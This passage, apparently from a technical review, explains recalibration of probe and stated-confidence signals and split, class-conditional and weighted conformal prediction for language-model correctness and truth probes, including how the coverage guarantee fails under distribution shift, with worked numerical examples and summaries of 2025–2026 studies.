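The best signal depends on how much the new data differ from the data used to fit the scale. All recalibration in the table uses labels from the original source.

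| Change in the data | Raw rivals against the probe | Recalibrated rivals against the probe |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same source | Probe better calibrated | Stated confidence equals the probe on trivia and can beat it on MATH |
| Other factual questions with lower accuracy | Probe much better calibrated | Probe still much better calibrated |
| News questions from other outlets | Probe somewhat better calibrated | Not tested |
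| Harder mathematics, ordinary model | Probe better than token probability | Probe better than token probability |
| Harder mathematics, calibration-trained model | No raw ECE reported | Stated confidence slightly better calibrated, probe better at ranking |
| Ten answer options instead of four | Probe somewhat better calibrated | Not tested |

Recalibrated stated confidence is often enough when labels from the original source are available and no shift is expected, and it doesn't require access to activations. The strongest reason to use a probe is that the questions may stay similar in kind but become much harder. The trivia probe's scores fell along with accuracy on other factual questions, but they were poorly calibrated on mathematics.

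If labels from the new data are available, we can recalibrate both signals on some of them and compare Brier scores on the rest. Liu and colleagues' weighted average and Li and colleagues' combined classifiers suggest that using both signals may be better than using either alone. If there are no labels, we can use agreement between fresh samples, which has performed best under shift among the signals that don't need labels.

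All these signals can fail on a misconception that the model holds consistently. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* presented each multiple-choice question with its options in four orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the average confidence from each source was between 0.65 and 0.89, and the probe's was 0.67. Repeated sampling would not reveal such an error because the samples would agree, and recalibration cannot separate these answers from right ones with the same score.

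## Conformal prediction with probe scores

Conformal prediction uses the same labelled items as Platt scaling to give each new item a set of possible labels, and it guarantees how often the set contains the right one. This guarantee holds however badly calibrated the probe is, but it usually fails when the new items differ from the labelled ones. The sets may also be uninformative.

### The procedure

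Suppose we have a trained correctness probe and n labelled answers that we did not use to train it. Split conformal prediction has four steps.

1. Choose a nonconformity score, which is higher when a label fits the probe's output less well. For a probe score p, we can use 1 − p for the label "correct" and p for the label "incorrect".
2. Compute the nonconformity score of each held-out answer, using its actual label.
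3. Sort these n values and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here α is the error rate we accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new answer, keep every label whose nonconformity score is at most the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value. The next table shows the sets if that value is 0.60.

| Probe score | Nonconformity of "correct" | Nonconformity of "incorrect" | Set |
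|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | {correct} |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | {correct, incorrect} |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | {incorrect} |

A set with both labels doesn't determine which one is correct. A set can also be empty, as it would be for an answer with a probe score of 0.55 if the threshold were 0.30. With fewer than nine held-out answers, the required rank is larger than the number of those answers, so the method always returns both labels.

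### Why the guarantee holds

The set contains the actual label with probability at least 1 − α if the new answer and the 99 held-out answers are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The new answer's nonconformity score, computed with its actual label, is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The set excludes the actual label only if the new score is above the 90th smallest held-out score, which requires a rank from 91 to 100. This happens with probability 10%, or less if there are ties.

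This argument holds even if p is not an accurate probability. It assumes that we fixed the probe beforehand, because a probe usually fits its training items better than new ones. Ten answers to each of ten questions are also a poor substitute for answers to 100 separate questions, because answers to a new question are not exchangeable with the answers to those ten.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible held-out samples as well as new answers. If no scores are tied, coverage varies between held-out samples of 99 answers with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

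### Coverage is not accuracy among accepted answers

An invented example with 1,000 new answers, 300 of them right, separates four quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Set | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| {correct} | 180 | 40 |
| {correct, incorrect} | 60 | 160 |
| {incorrect} | 60 | 500 |

Conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage, which is 90% here because the sets miss the actual label for 60 right and 40 wrong answers. Coverage is 80% for right answers and 94% for wrong ones. If we accept only the 220 answers with the set {correct}, 18% of the accepted answers are wrong. The probe can also be miscalibrated on these answers. If their average score is 0.95, for example, the probe is overconfident, because only 82% are right.

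In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the error rate among accepted answers from the confident-error rate, which is the share of all questions that a system answers wrongly instead of abstaining. In the example, the confident-error rate is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. Dividing it by the 22% of answers accepted gives the 18% error rate among accepted answers. A system that rarely answers can therefore meet a strict limit on confident errors even if the answers it gives are unreliable.

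### Badly calibrated scores with valid coverage

The earlier example of fifty statements in five equal groups shows how miscalibration affects the prediction sets. We assume that a large held-out sample has the same mix of scores and labels, and we set α to 0.1.

| Share true | Set from calibrated scores | Set after tripling the logits | Set after adding 3 to the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | {false} | {false} | {true, false} |
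| 0.30 | {true, false} | {true, false} | {true, false} |
| 0.50 | {true, false} | {true, false} | {true, false} |
| 0.70 | {true, false} | {true, false} | {true} |
| 0.90 | {true} | {true} | {true} |
| Coverage | 96% | 96% | 92% |

Coverage is above 90% in every column because the scores have many ties. Tripling the logits doesn't change the prediction sets, since it preserves the order of the nonconformity scores. Adding 3 to the logits, however, puts "true" in every prediction set, even in the group where 90% of statements are false. Coverage is then 100% for true statements and 84% for false ones. Platt scaling before the conformal step would restore the results in the first column.

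A reversed probe is worse. If it gives every true statement a score of 0.02 and every false one 0.98, every held-out nonconformity score is 0.98, and so is the threshold. The prediction set for every new statement then contains both labels, so coverage is 100% but the sets are uninformative.

### How a shift breaks the guarantee

In these examples, the held-out items had the same fault as the new ones, so setting the threshold on them compensated for it. Exchangeability fails if the fault appears only after we have set the threshold. Suppose we set a threshold of 0.70 from the calibrated scores, and a new writing style then adds 3 to every logit. The four highest groups all get the set {true}, and only the lowest group gets both labels. Coverage falls from 96% to 68%, although AUROC is still 0.82. If the new style tripled the logits instead, coverage would fall to 84%.

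A reversed ranking can reduce coverage to zero. Suppose a probe scores true affirmative statements 0.98 and false ones 0.02, which gives a threshold of 0.02. If the probe reverses these scores on negated statements, each of their prediction sets contains only the wrong label.

### Separate thresholds for each class

A change in the base rate alone can also lower coverage. In the example of 1,000 answers, coverage was 80% for right answers and 94% for wrong ones. If the share of right answers rises from 30% to 80% and nothing else changes, average coverage falls from 90% to 83%.

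Class-conditional thresholds prevent this. We compute one threshold from the held-out correct answers and another from the held-out incorrect ones, then compare each candidate label with its own threshold. Under label shift, new answers in each class are exchangeable with held-out answers in that class, so the ranking argument applies to each class separately. If coverage is at least 90% in both classes, it is at least 90% in any mixture of them. Unlike the base-rate correction for probabilities, this method doesn't require an estimate of the new base rate.

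The coverage guarantee does not control the error rate among accepted answers, meaning those whose prediction set is {correct}. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 new answers are right, and the sets miss the actual label for 10% of the 950 wrong ones. If no sets are empty, 95 wrong answers get the set {correct}. At most 50 right answers get the same set, so at least 65% of the accepted answers are wrong.

The method also fails if the scores within a class change, which is likely for a correctness probe when questions become harder.

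### A three-way truth probe

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, applied conformal prediction directly to truth probes. They argue that a probe should be able to classify a statement as true, false or neither, since a model may know nothing about it. Their "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their datasets on cities, medicines and word definitions each contain 6,903 to 8,500 statements, including negated ones. They set aside about a fifth of each dataset for the conformal step and kept each statement in the same split as its negation.

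The probe uses the activations of all the tokens in a statement, because the last token may not be the most informative. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad first train a support vector machine on the assumption that at least one token in each positive statement carries the signal. They then relabel the highest-scoring tokens in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and fit an ordinary linear support vector machine to the relabelled tokens. They train three such probes, one to separate each class from the other two, and convert the probes' outputs into three probabilities.

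The nonconformity score for a label y is

(1 − (p_y − largest other probability)) / 2.

When the probabilities are 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither, the labels' nonconformity scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. The target coverage is 90%, and the probe abstains unless exactly one label remains in the prediction set.

The study covers 16 language models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. It measures performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. The table shows averages over the models. The last two columns show results on the two datasets the probe was not trained on.

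| Training data | Same dataset, all statements | Other datasets, all statements | Other datasets, without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Medicines | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Word definitions | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The last column looks much better partly because it leaves out the statements on which the probe abstained. These figures measure how well the probe classifies statements from a new dataset, not whether its prediction sets still have 90% coverage there.

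Within a dataset, we can estimate coverage from the published confusion matrices and the number of statements in each class.

| Model and dataset | One label, right | One label, wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cities | 90% | 2% | 9% |
| Llama-3-8B, word definitions | 91% | 8% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B-it, medicines | 60% | 9% | 31% |

All three rows are consistent with the 90% target. On cities, the most probable label is nearly always right, so the abstentions are probably empty sets, which count as misses. On medicines, the abstentions are probably sets of several labels, including the right one.

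The estimates also show that average coverage can hide both how coverage varies by type of statement and how often a given label is wrong. If the abstentions on cities are empty sets, coverage is 87% for true statements, 86% for false ones and 100% for invented ones. On medicines, about 20% of the statements that Gemma's probe labels "true" are false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad interpret an empty set as a sign that a statement is too unusual to classify, but on cities the probe abstains on 11% to 13% of ordinary true and false statements. Without ties, the method keeps average coverage close to 90% at α = 0.1. If a probe's most probable label is right more often than that, the probe has to return some empty sets to keep coverage near 90%. A smaller α would leave fewer ordinary statements unlabelled.

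They also added conformal sets to two-class probes, using only true and false statements to set the threshold. An invented statement should then get an empty set, but the difference-of-means probe for Llama-3-8B labelled most invented statements about cities true or false. The conformal guarantee does not apply to these statements because the held-out data contained none like them.

### Tests of coverage under shift

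The following tests use scores from model outputs or separate verifiers rather than probes. They show how conformal methods behave when exchangeability fails, but not how much coverage those methods would lose with probe scores.

The clearest figures come from *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026), which kept the questions and trained models the same but varied the numerical precision and output temperature. On MMLU-Pro, they fixed the test setting at 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, then set the threshold using each of 12 settings, with a target coverage of 90%.

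| Setting used for the threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The same setting | 90.2% |
| Another setting, average | 63.9% |
| Another setting, worst case | 50.8% |

Low temperatures caused most of the failures. If the right option in a two-option question has a logit 2 below the other option's, its nonconformity score is 0.73 at a temperature of 2 but 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5. A threshold set at the higher temperature can then exclude right answers at the lower one. The loss of coverage varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target.

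Temperature would not affect a probe that reads a fixed text, because it acts after the last layer and leaves the activations unchanged. Numerical precision would still affect such a probe, as it did the ranking of Rathmayr and colleagues' probes.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a version of conformal prediction for long texts in which the model also receives reference documents. The method splits each held-out text into claims, scores them, and finds the lowest cutoff above which every claim is true. With 99 texts and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these cutoffs. If we remove every claim that scores at or below this threshold from a new text, the probability that no false claim remains is at least 90%. This guarantee doesn't assume that claims within a text are independent, because the method uses only one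 cutoff per text to set the threshold.

The scores came from models that check whether a reference supports a claim and from language models asked to rate each claim. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee was not robust to distribution shifts or distracting material, so the calibration data have to match the conditions of use closely. At strict targets, the filter often left texts empty or uninformative. An empty text counts as factual, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how many texts keep at least one claim and measuring factuality only on those texts.

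Gu and colleagues applied a related method, conformal risk control, to models that sample several chains of reasoning. The confidence score is the winning answer's share of the votes, with each vote weighted by the estimated quality of its chain, and the system abstains if the score is too low. On GSM8K, it abstained on fewer than 5% of problems and was right on 90.1% of the rest, compared with 82.3% for a simple majority vote on all problems. Across four benchmarks and four models, confident-error rates matched their targets to within sampling variation.

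This guarantee also requires exchangeability, but a small labelled sample from a new source is enough to set a new threshold. The usual choice is the lowest threshold at which (confident errors + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α. With 25 labelled prompts from the new source and α = 0.1, this allows one confident error, since 2/26 is below 0.1 and 3/26 is above. If the 25 prompts are a random sample of the new source's data, the expected confident-error rate is again at most 10%.

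### Weighted and group-wise thresholds

Other remedies try to work without target labels. Weighted conformal prediction gives each held-out item an importance weight, as in recalibration. It assigns the new item's weight to an infinitely high score, then adds up the weights from the lowest score and sets the threshold at the score where the sum reaches 1 − α of the total. With exact weights, this restores the guarantee under covariate shift.

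The method becomes uninformative if few held-out items resemble the target data. Suppose 99 held-out items each have a weight of 0.1 and the new item has a weight of 10. The held-out items make up about half the total weight. The threshold is infinite, so the set contains every label.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimate the importance weights from sentence embeddings, which typically have 384 to 1,024 entries. By default, they also replace the new item's weight with the largest held-out weight to avoid useless sets. In the example, that weight is 0.1, so the threshold is again the ordinary one, the 90th smallest score, and the method does not correct for the shift. In experiments on MMLU, their method had more reliable coverage than the ordinary one, especially under large shifts between subjects.

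The target data may also mix familiar groups in new proportions. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate these proportions. Suppose a threshold of 0.60 covers 96 of 99 held-out items from an easy subject and 84 of 99 from a hard one. If we divide by 100 to count the new item, estimated coverage is 90% for an equal mixture but 85% if nine tenths of the new items are hard. In the second case, the method raises the threshold until the estimate is back at 90%.

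Wang and colleagues prove that this works for a whole batch of test items if the classifier's estimated proportions are right on average. When the groups are unknown, they use a heuristic that gives more weight to held-out items whose embeddings resemble the new item's. In their language experiments, a weighted method for detecting false short answers stayed closer to its target detection rate than the unweighted version.

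A more cautious approach is to compute a threshold for each group or model setting and use the largest. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this gives valid coverage in every setting included, and therefore in any mixture of them. Larger thresholds give larger sets, and with only two labels, a set with more than one label is an abstention. Doula and Mühlhäuser also propose using the model's output to narrow down the settings first. Part of the permitted error rate must then allow for mistakes in that step, so the sets can be even larger.

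| Remedy | What it needs from the target | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold from target labels | A few dozen labelled items | They are a random sample of the target data |
| Class-conditional thresholds | Nothing | Scores within each class did not change |
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled inputs | The label's probability given the input did not change, and the datasets overlap |
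| Weighting by estimated group | Unlabelled inputs | The target is a new mixture of known groups |
| Weighting by similarity | The new item only | Similar embeddings indicate similar errors |
| Largest threshold | A list of possible groups or settings | The target is one of them or a mixture |

Importance weights are as hard to estimate from activations for conformal prediction as for recalibration. If the probe's ranking reverses on an unfamiliar kind of statement, none of the methods without target labels can handle the shift unless their prediction sets become so large that they exclude nothing.

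A small target sample is more reliable, although its threshold is noisy. With 25 labelled items and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 24th smallest score. Coverage averages about 92%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between samples, and falls below 83% in roughly one sample in twenty.
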